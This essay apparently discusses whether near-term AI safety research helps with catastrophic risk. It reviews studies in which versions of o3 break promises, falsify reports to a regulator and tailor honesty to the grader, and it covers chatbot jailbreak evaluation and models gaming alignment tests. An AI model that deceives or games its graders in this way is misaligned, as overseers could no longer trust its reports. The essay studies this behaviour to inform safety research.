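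Quotation marks are harmless, so the team also tested honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leaders wanted honesty. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly kept its promise once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

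Højmark and colleagues tested two models that outside researchers had trained to hack their rewards. Both were more sensitive to the grader than their unmodified versions. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This brings reward hacking much closer to the core difficulty. A model that is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty has no reason to be honest about things nobody can check, and an AI more capable than its overseers would do many things they could not check. The obvious fix, training the model on more varied cases, may only teach it more about graders. Someone who dismissed the bleach-pouring robot in 2016 as a minor engineering problem would have missed that the problem led towards the core difficulty.

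But so far, this work has done more to reveal the problem than to solve it. Højmark and colleagues offer a way to measure reward-seeking but not a way to fix it, and because their versions of o3 had no safety training, the results do not show how the released product would behave. The case is also an imperfect test of the dilution argument. The team discusses AI that behaves perfectly while its developers are testing it and very differently afterwards, so it clearly had the core difficulty in mind. Commercial training runs produced the behaviour, but people thinking about more dangerous systems recognised what it might mean. Researchers who only wanted a better programming assistant might have fixed the visible cheating without investigating further.

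### Nine thousand papers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model err. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the computer security specialist Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph that a model had correctly labelled a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, the model was 99% confident that the cat was guacamole. Carlini, who described himself as one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment, said that nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. Researchers cared about the mistake because it revealed a weakness in machine learning generally.

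Researchers turned the study of adversarial examples into a narrow contest with clear rules. In a common version, an attacker may change each pixel by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the defender tries to build a model that still gives the right label. Everyone could compare scores, and reviewers could easily see what a paper claimed. In 2019 Carlini put the number of papers on adversarial machine learning at over 1,000, with more than one new paper a day. Several hundred of them proposed defences, and he said in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that other researchers had quickly broken most of these. In 2020 he found newer defences repeating a known flaw from 2018, even though their inventors had argued at length that they had avoided it. He still believed in the research but worried about how many broken defences the best conferences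 were accepting.

By the time Carlini spoke to the alignment researchers, there were over nine thousand papers. He showed how a defence published that year at a leading security conference had failed. The model labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly and, in its inventors' own test, appeared even more accurate under attack, which should have aroused suspicion. When Carlini changed one character in the test code, accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Progress on the best defences had also slowed. Extending the 2020 trend in record accuracy under attack would have predicted about 90% by the time of his talk, but progress levelled off. He said the field had made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do.

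This record is worse than it sounds, because feedback on image defences is unusually good. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new one worked. Researchers in this field had the "recognition function" that Yudkowsky thinks alignment lacks, and they still published many results that did not hold up. A good test evidently helps little if authors apply it badly and reviewers don't check.

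Nobody has such a test for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that research on attacks against these models is in a worse state than the older work on images. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but with a chatbot someone must decide whether an answer is harmful, and researchers commonly leave this to another language model. Such judges often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters out whatever the judge flags can then score almost perfectly without stopping the harmful answers that the judge misses. Human experts also still find attacks that automated searches do not, so a defence that passes every automated test can still fail against a skilled person.

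Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to fool on average, but they think worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. They also think the rare successful attack matters more as models become more capable.

The weakness also bears directly on the core difficulty, because many alignment plans use a helper model to judge or guide the main AI. For example, a reward model predicts how people would rate a text assistant's answers. During training, the assistant is in effect searching for answers that the reward model scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rates popular alignment plans by whether the main AI would have the ability and the incentive to exploit its helper. The ratings are subjective,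 but they assign at least some risk to every plan and a high risk to several, including scalable oversight.

These researchers chose a relevant problem, often for reasons unrelated to extinction, and mostly failed to solve it. Their failure is still useful. Carlini advised alignment researchers to make sure that solving adversarial examples is not a necessary step in their plans, because "if it is, you're going to lose". A group that took this advice in time could avoid spending years on a method that depends on a helper that can't be fooled. This is a form of transfer, though probably not one that anyone writing the nine thousand papers intended.

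The record also does not show that narrow problems are a waste of time, and Rando and colleagues recommend more work on them when the purpose is scientific understanding. Researchers knew that limiting the change to each pixel was artificial, but a model that cannot resist small changes cannot resist large ones either, and a field that makes no progress on the simple version has little hope of solving the full one. Rando and colleagues object to papers that blur the line between scientific understanding and real-world security. A researcher can demonstrate a real danger in a deployed system without much formal precision, or study a precise toy problem without claiming to have made any real system secure. Many critics of near-term work could accept this distinction.

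### What the safety tests were measuring

If a company builds a larger model and its score on a safety test goes up, the company can advertise the improvement as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after this practice and examines which tests allow it.

Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They took 26 chat models and combined each one's results on a dozen ordinary tests, in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, into a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated and −100% means one is the reverse of the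 other. The team counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 68%.

A higher score means a safer model in every row of this selection from their results:

| What the test measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
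| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Treating groups equally when making decisions | 33% |
| Resisting three kinds of attack on chatbots | −28% to −43% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests Ren and colleagues examined largely measured general capability. They conclude that safety researchers should leave the problems covered by those tests to general progress and work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

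Their results differ from what critics of dilution would expect, since researchers who feared catastrophe still chose tests that mostly track capability. Bias in automated decisions is a standard example of a near-term concern, and the main bias tests measured something distinct from capability. Scalable oversight is much closer to the core difficulty and, according to Ren and colleagues, especially popular among researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who are sympathetic to effective altruism. Yet the tests used in that research had some of the highest correlations with capability.

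The comparison is somewhat unfair to scalable oversight, however. Researchers in that field use graduate-level science questions to test whether a less knowledgeable person can get the truth out of a more knowledgeable AI. The relevant measure is how often the person ends up with the right answer, but Ren's team correlated capability with how many questions the AI can answer alone. They reply that existing evaluations do not separate the two and that much of the work has in practice become a way of improving models at mathematics. That is a good criticism of the evaluations, but it does not show that the underlying problem will go away as models improve.

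A low correlation does not show that a test is relevant to extinction either. Ren and colleagues say it does not establish whether a test is any good, and even an excellent bias test could have no bearing on extinction. A high correlation can also mislead. People may prefer a stronger model's answers, and so raise its score, because the answers are better or because the model has become better at making poor answers look good. The largest models in the study were also small by today's standards, and the results may not hold for an AI that can deliberately deceive its examiners.

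Ren and colleagues share Soares's suspicion that people label capability work as alignment, but they propose almost the opposite remedy. Soares wants more attention to a theoretical picture of what could go wrong with very capable systems. Ren and colleagues accept that speculation can identify dangers, such as systems that resist correction, but think it has been a bad guide to which machine learning problems to study, because plausible arguments about these problems so often turned out to be wrong when tested empirically. They want every new safety test to be reported with how strongly its scores correlate with models' general capabilities.

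By 2026 researchers had another reason to distrust good scores. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests, as reward-seeking would lead them to do. A model can score well because it is more capable, because it is better aligned, or because it has learned what examiners reward, and correlating its score with capability only helps detect the first.

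### Would success carry over to stronger systems?

Critics such as Soares and Yudkowsky argue that even if a test does measure alignment and a current model passes it, this shows little about an AI capable enough to be dangerous, because some failures appear only when a system can get away with them.

Anthropic had to address this problem in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), a long assessment of the danger from its own models, which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Part of the argument is that experience with earlier models is evidence that newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The report lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may notice more often than the company believes that they are being tested.

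In October, METR, the independent organisation that Joe Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its success in aligning the models. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

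Jurkovic and colleagues found that the evidence so far cannot settle whether current alignment methods will work on stronger systems. This is a problem for anyone who sees today's well-behaved models as evidence that near-term alignment work transfers. If a model is safe mainly because it could not cause a catastrophe, its safety is weak evidence that its training methods work, and that safety will disappear as its successors become more capable.

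People who think alignment has gone well so far can share this worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones.

A forum critic argued in 2026 that researchers also err when they apply ideas about superintelligence to present models. Some experimenters give a model conflicting goals in a dramatic scenario, watch it lie or protect itself, and report an early sign of dangerous ambition. The critic thought such results showed only that the model could reason its way through the story and that its training was fragile. By the experimenters' logic, a model that writes fluently about universal oneness would be evidence that future AI will be deeply spiritual. The critic accepted that superintelligence is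 dangerous and feared that weak experiments would discredit good arguments for that view.

The work on reward-seeking mostly escapes this objection. Højmark and colleagues gave the same model opposite beliefs about the grader and compared earlier with later versions, rather than relying on a single alarming response. They found a growing tendency to please that was largely specific to the grader. If the late version of o3 had merely been acting out a story about a broken promise, its behaviour probably would not have depended so heavily on what it believed about the grader. Such a trend is also better evidence about future systems than one good or bad result, because it indicates the direction of change, although it could still stop or reverse.

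The same critic complained that much research motivated by extinction risk ends up as product safety, which companies would pay for anyway. Safer autonomous vehicles, for instance, would mostly lead to more autonomous vehicles, which is close to Wei Dai's claim that solving legible problems hastens deployment. A charity might prefer to spend its money elsewhere for these reasons, but research that companies would pay for can still help with the core difficulty.

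### What seems to predict transfer

Near-term work is more likely to help with the core difficulty if it addresses a problem that general progress won't solve. General progress gave language models the knowledge that people dislike broken vases, which solved part of the 2016 problem of the robot and the vase. But it may not make models act on what they have learned. Ren and colleagues found that knowledge of ethics rose with capability, while ethical behaviour in games tended to decline. Reward-seeking is also a fault in how a model uses its knowledge.

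It is not enough that a problem persists as models become more capable, and researchers give conflicting advice about such problems. Resistance to adversarial attack did not improve with capability, so by the standard of Ren and colleagues it is a good subject for safety research. Carlini would reply that the problem persists because it is extremely hard, and that an alignment plan should avoid depending on a solution. Both can be right if funders treat the subject as basic research that may take decades while alignment researchers look for plans that work without a solution.

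Near-term work is also more likely to remain useful if its experiments can distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that is good only because somebody is checking. The simulated robot among the vases did not know it was in an experiment, but developers can rely less on such ignorance as AIs become more capable. The study of o3 already allowed for this by changing the model's beliefs without announcing a test.

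Finally, researchers have to keep studying the problem in newer systems. Reward hacking stayed relevant because researchers looked for it again in language models, then asked how else the cheating affected those models. Much of the work on adversarial images, by contrast, went into improving scores on the same test. But changing the problem also has a drawback. Rando and colleagues show that researchers who moved on to chatbots lost the clear rules they had used to tell whether a defence worked.

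These patterns come from a handful of cases and are easier to see in hindsight, so they are weak grounds for predicting which of today's projects will matter. None of them depends directly on whether a researcher fears catastrophe. A security specialist can find a lasting weakness without thinking about extinction, while an alignment researcher preoccupied with it can spend years on a test that mostly measures capability. The fear probably matters most when researchers need to leave a well-defined problem for a vaguer question about stronger systems, because that move hurts their publication record and they need some other motive to make it.

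## Do researchers come to fear catastrophe by working on safety?

Recruiters who don't mention catastrophe can answer the charge of dilution by saying that newcomers will come to fear catastrophe through their work. Someone might join to stop a robot from breaking vases, work on such problems for a few years, see how badly the solutions would hold up in a more capable system, and become frightened. If this usually happens, what people believed when they joined hardly matters, because the dilution will slowly reverse.

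Some researchers have changed their minds about extinction, a few of them famously. But someone who works on AI safety for five years also hears other people's arguments and watches AI improve, so the work, the arguments or the improvements could have caused the change. If the work itself makes researchers concerned, recruiters can leave catastrophe out and wait. If the arguments do, someone has to make them, and recruiters who don't mention catastrophe leave that to others. If better AI does, researchers everywhere should start to worry at about the same time, whatever they work on and however they joined.

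### Bengio's long delay

Yoshua Bengio's change of mind is unusually well documented. Krueger remembers him in 2015 blaming science fiction for the fears and arguing that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), an interview for MIT Technology Review, is consistent with this memory. In it, Bengio said that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI, and that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field. He agreed that people ought to discuss the eventual consequences, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over.

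He then spent years on nearer-term problems of this kind, including biases that could lead to discrimination, and from 2020 to 2022 he led an international working group on responsible AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he wrote that during that period he had thought AI research was going well and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Little of this work was technical alignment research, so his case is an imperfect test. Still, he thought seriously about the harms of AI for about five years without coming to fear catastrophe.

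He had also read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, about keeping control of superhuman AI, before it came out. He wrote that he had understood its arguments "intellectually" but had not fully taken in what they meant for him and his career. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he was glad that somebody else was studying safety.

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had been trying to add to neural networks, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. As his concern grew, he started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

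So better AI came before the study of safety, but the earlier arguments may have had more effect than was apparent at the time. How worried a person is depends roughly on two guesses multiplied together: the chance that very capable AI arrives soon, and the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose two researchers in 2019 both put the first chance at 5%. One has never heard the arguments and puts the second at 2%, while the other has read Russell's book and puts it at 20%. Their overall estimates are 0.1% and 1%, so neither is very worried, and a survey that year would have suggested that the book had made almost no difference. After ChatGPT's release, both raise the first chance to 80%, which brings their overall estimates to 1.6% and 16%.

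A little evidence suggests that argument had begun to change Bengio's mind before then. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2016 interview, a doctoral student from his laboratory reported speaking with him about the issue several times and said that Bengio "has moved on this issue". About six years later, another reader asked whether leading researchers had shifted further. The student answered that progress had continued at about the expected rate, or slightly faster, and that GPT-3 had helped somewhat.

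Bengio later judged himself more harshly in an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he called this motivated reasoning. By this account, his engagement with AI research delayed his concern, because the more he loved the work, the more he needed it to be safe. The letter was meant to persuade people to quit AI companies, and describing his own self-deception supports that aim. The 2023 essay also mentions looking the other way, but it puts more weight on how distant human-level AI had seemed.

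Researchers who study safety can accept that AI is dangerous without feeling that they have wasted their careers, because their work matters more if it is. The recruiters' answer is therefore more plausible for them than Bengio's history suggests. But it would also be convenient for them to believe that the problem they already study is the one that matters, so they could come to fear catastrophe without changing what they work on.

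### Carlini goes to dinner

Nicholas Carlini's case is a better test, because his speciality, attacks on machine learning models, is a technical safety problem. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini went as Google's representative and wanted to argue against OpenAI's caution, which he thought was unreasonable. He already knew how easily models could be fooled and how often the defences failed, but this had not made him afraid of the models.

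By March 2025, Carlini was worried. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), which he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, he concluded that he had been right to think GPT-2 was harmless, but for the wrong reasons. In his view, it was harmless only because it was incompetent. He set out the argument he thought would have persuaded him in 2019, which starts from the claim that language models will become much more capable.

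His research did affect what he feared. He expects that once models can take actions in the real world, people will exploit the weaknesses he studies, for example by tricking a bank's model into approving thousands of fraudulent loans. He knew how poor the defences were, so he had more to worry about than most people when models improved. But he already knew much of this in 2019, so the improvement in models seems to be what changed his mind.

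Carlini has only partly come to fear catastrophe. He stresses large-scale fraud, surveillance, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. He does not dismiss extinction, but he considers it less likely than any of these and thinks it would come later. He fits the term "concerned researcher" only loosely, because catastrophe is not the main reason he gives for his worry.

Recruiters who avoid mentioning catastrophe would probably agree with his view on persuasion. He has found that many reasonable researchers think extinction sounds like science fiction and then dismiss nearer dangers too, so he would start with the risks people find plausible. He regards extinction as further along the same spectrum, and he expects that people who accept the nearer risks will find it easier to extend their precautions to the later ones.

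Carlini gives two ways this could fail. AI might go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, leaving no time for the later steps. Or people might see the nearer harms happen and get used to them. Recruiting also has the problem that a researcher who comes to fear fraud and surveillance can stop there, with plenty to do, and never turn to the core difficulty.

### The change in 2021 and 2022

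Krueger saw a much wider change among his colleagues. When alignment first became popular, they asked him what it was and how it worked. In 2021 and 2022, established professors came to him and said he had been right about extinction, and asked what they should do. He says this was still far from everyone, but that the sceptics seemed to have become discouraged.

Much of this happened after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, so improvements in AI remain a good explanation. Krueger describes people who moved from trying to make language models work to worrying about how well they worked. But alignment research was also growing quickly in those years, and his account doesn't separate the professors who had taken it up from those who had only watched. His view of how common the change was is also biased, because he was known for worrying about extinction, which gave colleagues who became frightened a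 reason to come and see him that calmer colleagues lacked.

By his account, many researchers took up alignment from about 2020 without seriously engaging with the possibility of extinction. This counts against the recruiters' answer, because these people had done at least some of the work without becoming frightened. Perhaps they needed longer, but the work clearly did not change their minds quickly.

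It is hard to find clear examples of people who entered the field through a technical safety problem and came to fear catastrophe because of it. Dario Amodei was already debating superintelligence in 2013, so he is not a clear example, although his story about faulty speech recognisers makes him look like one.

Krueger's concern about catastrophe came before his research. He already thought that AI might replace humanity, but that the necessary technology was probably at least a century away. In late 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that showed a network writing text one character at a time. The text was mostly incoherent, but it included plausible new words. Krueger revised his estimate to a couple of decades and decided to join a deep learning group. As in the example of the two researchers, an old argument became urgent when the technology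 improved.

The lack of clear examples is only weak evidence. A researcher might grow uneasy over five years of failed experiments and later attribute the change to ChatGPT's release, because it has a date and makes a better story. People are not very good at knowing why they changed their minds, especially when the change was slow and left them little to remember.

### Ninety-seven conversations

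The effect of hearing the arguments is easier to study. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021. Gates presented two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers said whether they found each argument valid and why.

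Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 82 of 86 researchers replied to a follow-up email sent five to six months after their interviews. Of these, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, which is a high figure for an hour's conversation. The reply rate also suggests that frank talk about the danger did not offend many of them. During the interviews, 24 of 58 had said that they had changed their mind about something, but Gates tended to avoid asking people who seemed unpersuaded.

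The follow-up was a yes-or-no question that didn't cover the direction of the change, so someone who came away surer that the fears were silly could have answered yes. Researchers also sent their replies to the person who had interviewed them, which may have encouraged politeness. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked for an hour about something else.

Changes in behaviour were rarer, with only 15% saying that the interview had led them to do anything new in their work. None of that group had told Gates that they would be interested in alignment research, which Gates found strange. Researchers may have taken the question about alignment to be about whether they had room for a new project close to their own. Those who were interested wanted to know which problems suited their skills. Gates concluded that recruiters should bring concrete problems along with the arguments.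 This conclusion is good support for the contents of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but gives no reason to leave the arguments out.

Improvements in AI also affect whether researchers come to fear catastrophe. Gates found that people were rarely concerned about AGI unless they believed it would happen at all. Before ChatGPT, many researchers didn't believe this, so even a recruiter with excellent arguments would have failed to persuade them. People who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, but sympathetic people may also have been more likely to read about it.

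Gates also compared researchers from different branches of AI, including near-term safety. This is close to a direct test, because if working on safety produces concern, near-term safety researchers should be more receptive than others. But Gates considered the comparison too chaotic to trust, and described the results for near-term safety only as complicated.

Arguments can change people's views in the short run. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about the danger of superintelligence, 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. But they had chosen to attend and were already very worried, and nobody asked them again months later.

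### Joining first and believing later

A study of a political movement offers better evidence that conviction can follow participation. The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and concluded in *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008) that commitment to an issue is often a consequence of activism rather than its cause.

Munson collected the life histories of 82 pro-life activists, according to *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of his book. Only 13% had approached an organisation because of strong moral convictions. About half had been ambivalent about abortion, or had supported the right to it, before they took part. In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson counts only those who had held pro-choice beliefs at some point before joining, and puts them at almost one in four.

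Munson interviewed people in four regions, according to Daniel Cere's review in Commonweal, which describes how people usually joined the movement. A friend, relative or colleague who was already a member invited them to a meeting or protest at a turning point such as a first child, a new job or retirement, when they were open to something new. They went mostly for the company. One woman first attended a legislative hearing because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to. Newcomers developed firm beliefs only after they had started taking part and had got to know the other members. People with strong opinions but settled lives rarely became active.

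If anti-abortion activists can join the movement first and come to share its beliefs later, AI researchers presumably can too. But Munson's activists came to their beliefs among people who already held them. Cere thinks the book understates the influence of existing members, who deliberately make themselves available to newcomers and invite them to see themselves as part of the group. A student who takes up the vase problem in a laboratory where everyone else came for the same reason may go years without meeting anyone who fears extinction.

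Such a meeting is less likely in a more diluted field, so dilution weakens the process that is supposed to correct it. Suppose each newcomer works closely with five colleagues drawn at random. If half the field fears catastrophe, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the five does. If only 5% of the field does, the chance falls to about 23%.

Meeting a colleague who worries about catastrophe also helps only if the colleague talks about it. The cautious hints that Krueger remembers are a poor way to persuade anyone. Recruiting researchers without mentioning catastrophe should therefore do the least harm when they soon join people who discuss it freely. For example, it should do less harm to leave extinction out of an invitation to a workshop where half the guests discuss it over dinner than to leave it out of a paper that a student reads alone.

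Munson's findings have limits when applied to AI safety. A first-time protester who doesn't know what the protest is about will find out within minutes, but a researcher can spend a career on robustness without hearing about superintelligence. Social ties can also spread mistaken beliefs as easily as true ones, so a sceptic could accept all of Munson's findings and conclude that safety researchers got their fears from their friends.

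Munson's figures also describe only people who became activists, not everyone who attended a protest. About 41 of his 82 activists had started without firm anti-abortion views. The sample would look the same whether those 41 came from 100 unconvinced people who attended something or from 10,000, but the difference would matter greatly to a recruiter.

The stories from AI have this problem more severely, because they come mostly from people who chose to tell them. Bengio and Carlini wrote about changing their minds, but someone who has studied adversarial examples for ten years without becoming more worried has no such change to write about. The thousands of papers on the subject suggest that there could be many people like that. Gates's follow-up is more useful here because it includes people who were unmoved, about half of those who replied. But Gates had spent most of an hour talking to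 them about the danger, and a recruiter who doesn't mention catastrophe avoids that conversation.

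## Does a broader field crowd out the core work or supply what it lacked?

If many newcomers never come to fear catastrophe, a field that recruits without mentioning it could stay diluted permanently. A hypothetical example shows how much the newcomers would have to hinder core work to leave the field worse off.

In a hypothetical field of 100 people, everyone does core work. Recruiters who leave out catastrophe bring in another 900 people, 45 of whom (5%) do core work. The core share of the field falls from 100% to 14.5%, but the number of core workers rises from 100 to 145. The field gets less core work done only if the average effectiveness of core workers drops below about 69% of its old level (100 divided by 145).

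An open pitch would probably attract fewer people, but more of them would do core work. If 60% did, the open pitch could supply the same 45 core workers with 75 recruits, one-twelfth as many as the other pitch. But 60% may be too high, since researchers who fear catastrophe also drift towards legible problems. At 15%, the open pitch would need 300.

If moderate crowding from the newcomers makes everyone 20% less effective, the 145 core workers do the work of 116. The field is still better off than with no recruiting, but an open pitch that caused no crowding would achieve the same result with only 27 recruits.

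Nobody has measured whether a broader field crowds out the core work, or knows how many researchers a pitch that openly mentioned catastrophe would have attracted. In 2015, when extinction was close to taboo in machine learning, 75 researchers may have been a lot to hope for. By 2023 hundreds of scientists had signed a statement about it, though signing takes much less commitment than changing careers.

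### Competition for money

Newcomers could crowd out core work by taking its funding. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) discusses a similar complaint from people in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased software and loss of privacy. They say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from their field. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathises with AI safety, points out that this follows if the two fields share a fixed pool of money. But interest in one field may also persuade people that AI's effects on society matter in general, which would enlarge the pool so that both fields can gain.

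Häggström cites two early studies, though he considers neither conclusive. One found that attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023 after the risk of extinction from AI made headlines that spring. In the other, an experiment, people became more supportive of work on AI ethics after hearing about the concerns of AI safety. Both studies test whether alarm about extinction hurts work on present harms. Testing the dilution charge would require evidence on whether presenting AI safety more broadly hurts work on extinction. The two effects could differ, since a donor who has just heard that AI could kill everyone may give more to the whole area, while one who has heard that AI safety means reliable software may see no reason to fund work on less familiar risks.

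It also matters who pays the newcomers. A professor on a university salary costs a charity nothing, but an independent researcher who applies to the same small fund as the core workers competes with them directly. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into its work on "navigating transformative AI" from January 2024 to late 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the same funder spent only around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The periods and categories differ too much to give an exact share, but technical alignment seems to have received a small part of the money. Newcomers who are unconcerned about catastrophe are unlikely to be the reason, since Coefficient Giving itself fears catastrophe and evidently thought that other work, such as policy and training, would also reduce the risk.

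### Recognition and reassurance

Crowding can also make good work harder to recognise, and this depends more on the share of core workers in the field than on their number. Suppose each paper in the invented field goes to three reviewers picked at random. After the reticent pitch, the chance that none of the three does core work is about 63%. After the open pitch, with 145 core workers in a field of 175, it is about 0.5%. Even competent and fair reviewers who work on something else may not notice that a neat result has left out the difficult part of the problem.

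The academic literature gives some idea of what such a majority might work on. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sorts 383 papers on AI safety into eight kinds of risk. The papers were found by searching two research databases and following citations from 11 influential papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data and corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including whether an agent would let people correct it and what it might do if it could rewrite its own code. A funder who learned about AI safety from these papers would rarely read about the core difficulty.

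The search method partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers routinely call a method robust if it copes with noisy data. Their search also stopped in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where much core work appears. They acknowledge these limits. The count can't establish what share of the whole field is core work, and it isn't evidence that papers on noisy data displaced anything. Researchers would probably have written many of those papers anyway.

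Outsiders may also see a large field and assume that somebody is handling the core problem. A conversation with someone who assumed this prompted *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 2026), a short LessWrong post. They wrote that most of the safety community does other things, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, working on policy and designing restraints for models that may be misaligned. They listed only a few groups and people working directly on aligning superintelligence: Christiano's old group ARC, probably the new non-profit Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They did not say that everyone else was making a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment.

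One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The estimate included people improving the alignment of current models, because the commenter expected many of their techniques to remain important as AI becomes more powerful. The commenter had spent a lot of time on the standard arguments against this incremental work and found them unpersuasive, but also thought that machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalue the search for methods that would work at any level of ability.

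The complaint is older than the recent boom in AI safety. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay from 2023, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and said that barely anyone was tackling the core difficulties. If that was right, later growth can't have driven many people out of core work, because so few were doing it, but it could still have kept others from starting.

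### Losing the words

Newcomers to a growing field can also take over its founders' vocabulary, as happened to Drexler with "nanotechnology". Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher in quantum computing, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI safety for a year. According to Häggström, Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant more or less the same thing.

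People who want a narrower word could use "alignment", but companies now use it for making today's chatbots behave well. In the discussion of *PSA*, some participants thought the word should mostly refer to AGI and superintelligence. Others found it natural to ask whether a present model is aligned, and one thought it needlessly confrontational to tell people who study misalignment that they aren't working on alignment. A commenter elsewhere complained that whenever people worried about extinction invent a new word, somebody hijacks it. As a result, donors have no short way to ask for the work they want to fund.

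Newcomers also have a reasonable claim to the term "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object in *Views on AI aren't binary* that if "safety" refers only to extinction, then discrimination by police software is not a safety issue for the people it harms. A forum commenter described a researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause extinction flimsy but works on preventing deaths from faulty medical systems or autonomous weapons. This researcher is making AI safer, but others could accuse them of safetywashing for saying so.

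That commenter liked the term "existential safety" for the narrower subject. Someone in the discussion of *PSA* suggested separating "indefinitely scalable" alignment, meant for AI of any ability, from methods that only need to work on the first superintelligences. These phrases are clumsy, but that may protect them from dilution, since a company selling a chatbot has little reason to adopt them.

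### Do researchers' efforts add up?

The invented example assumes that 145 core workers get 45% more done than 100. Soares argued in 2023 that alignment research doesn't scale this way. In his experience, every skilled newcomer with real ideas starts a new line of research. He says Yudkowsky's research does nothing to speed up Christiano's, and Wentworth's arrival didn't do much for either. Assistants and the occasional like-minded colleague might make one such person twice as fast. In a model that Soares calls crappy, every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so the field needs 30 years however many people join it.

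In that model, extra core workers add nothing, and any crowding that slows down the existing ones only reduces output. In a milder version, output grows with the square root of the number of core workers. Then 145 of them produce about 20% more than 100, and a 17% drop in effectiveness cancels the gain, compared with 31% in the original example. This makes crowding more dangerous, but it favours open recruitment less than it might seem to, because the 45 core workers from an open pitch would add just as little.

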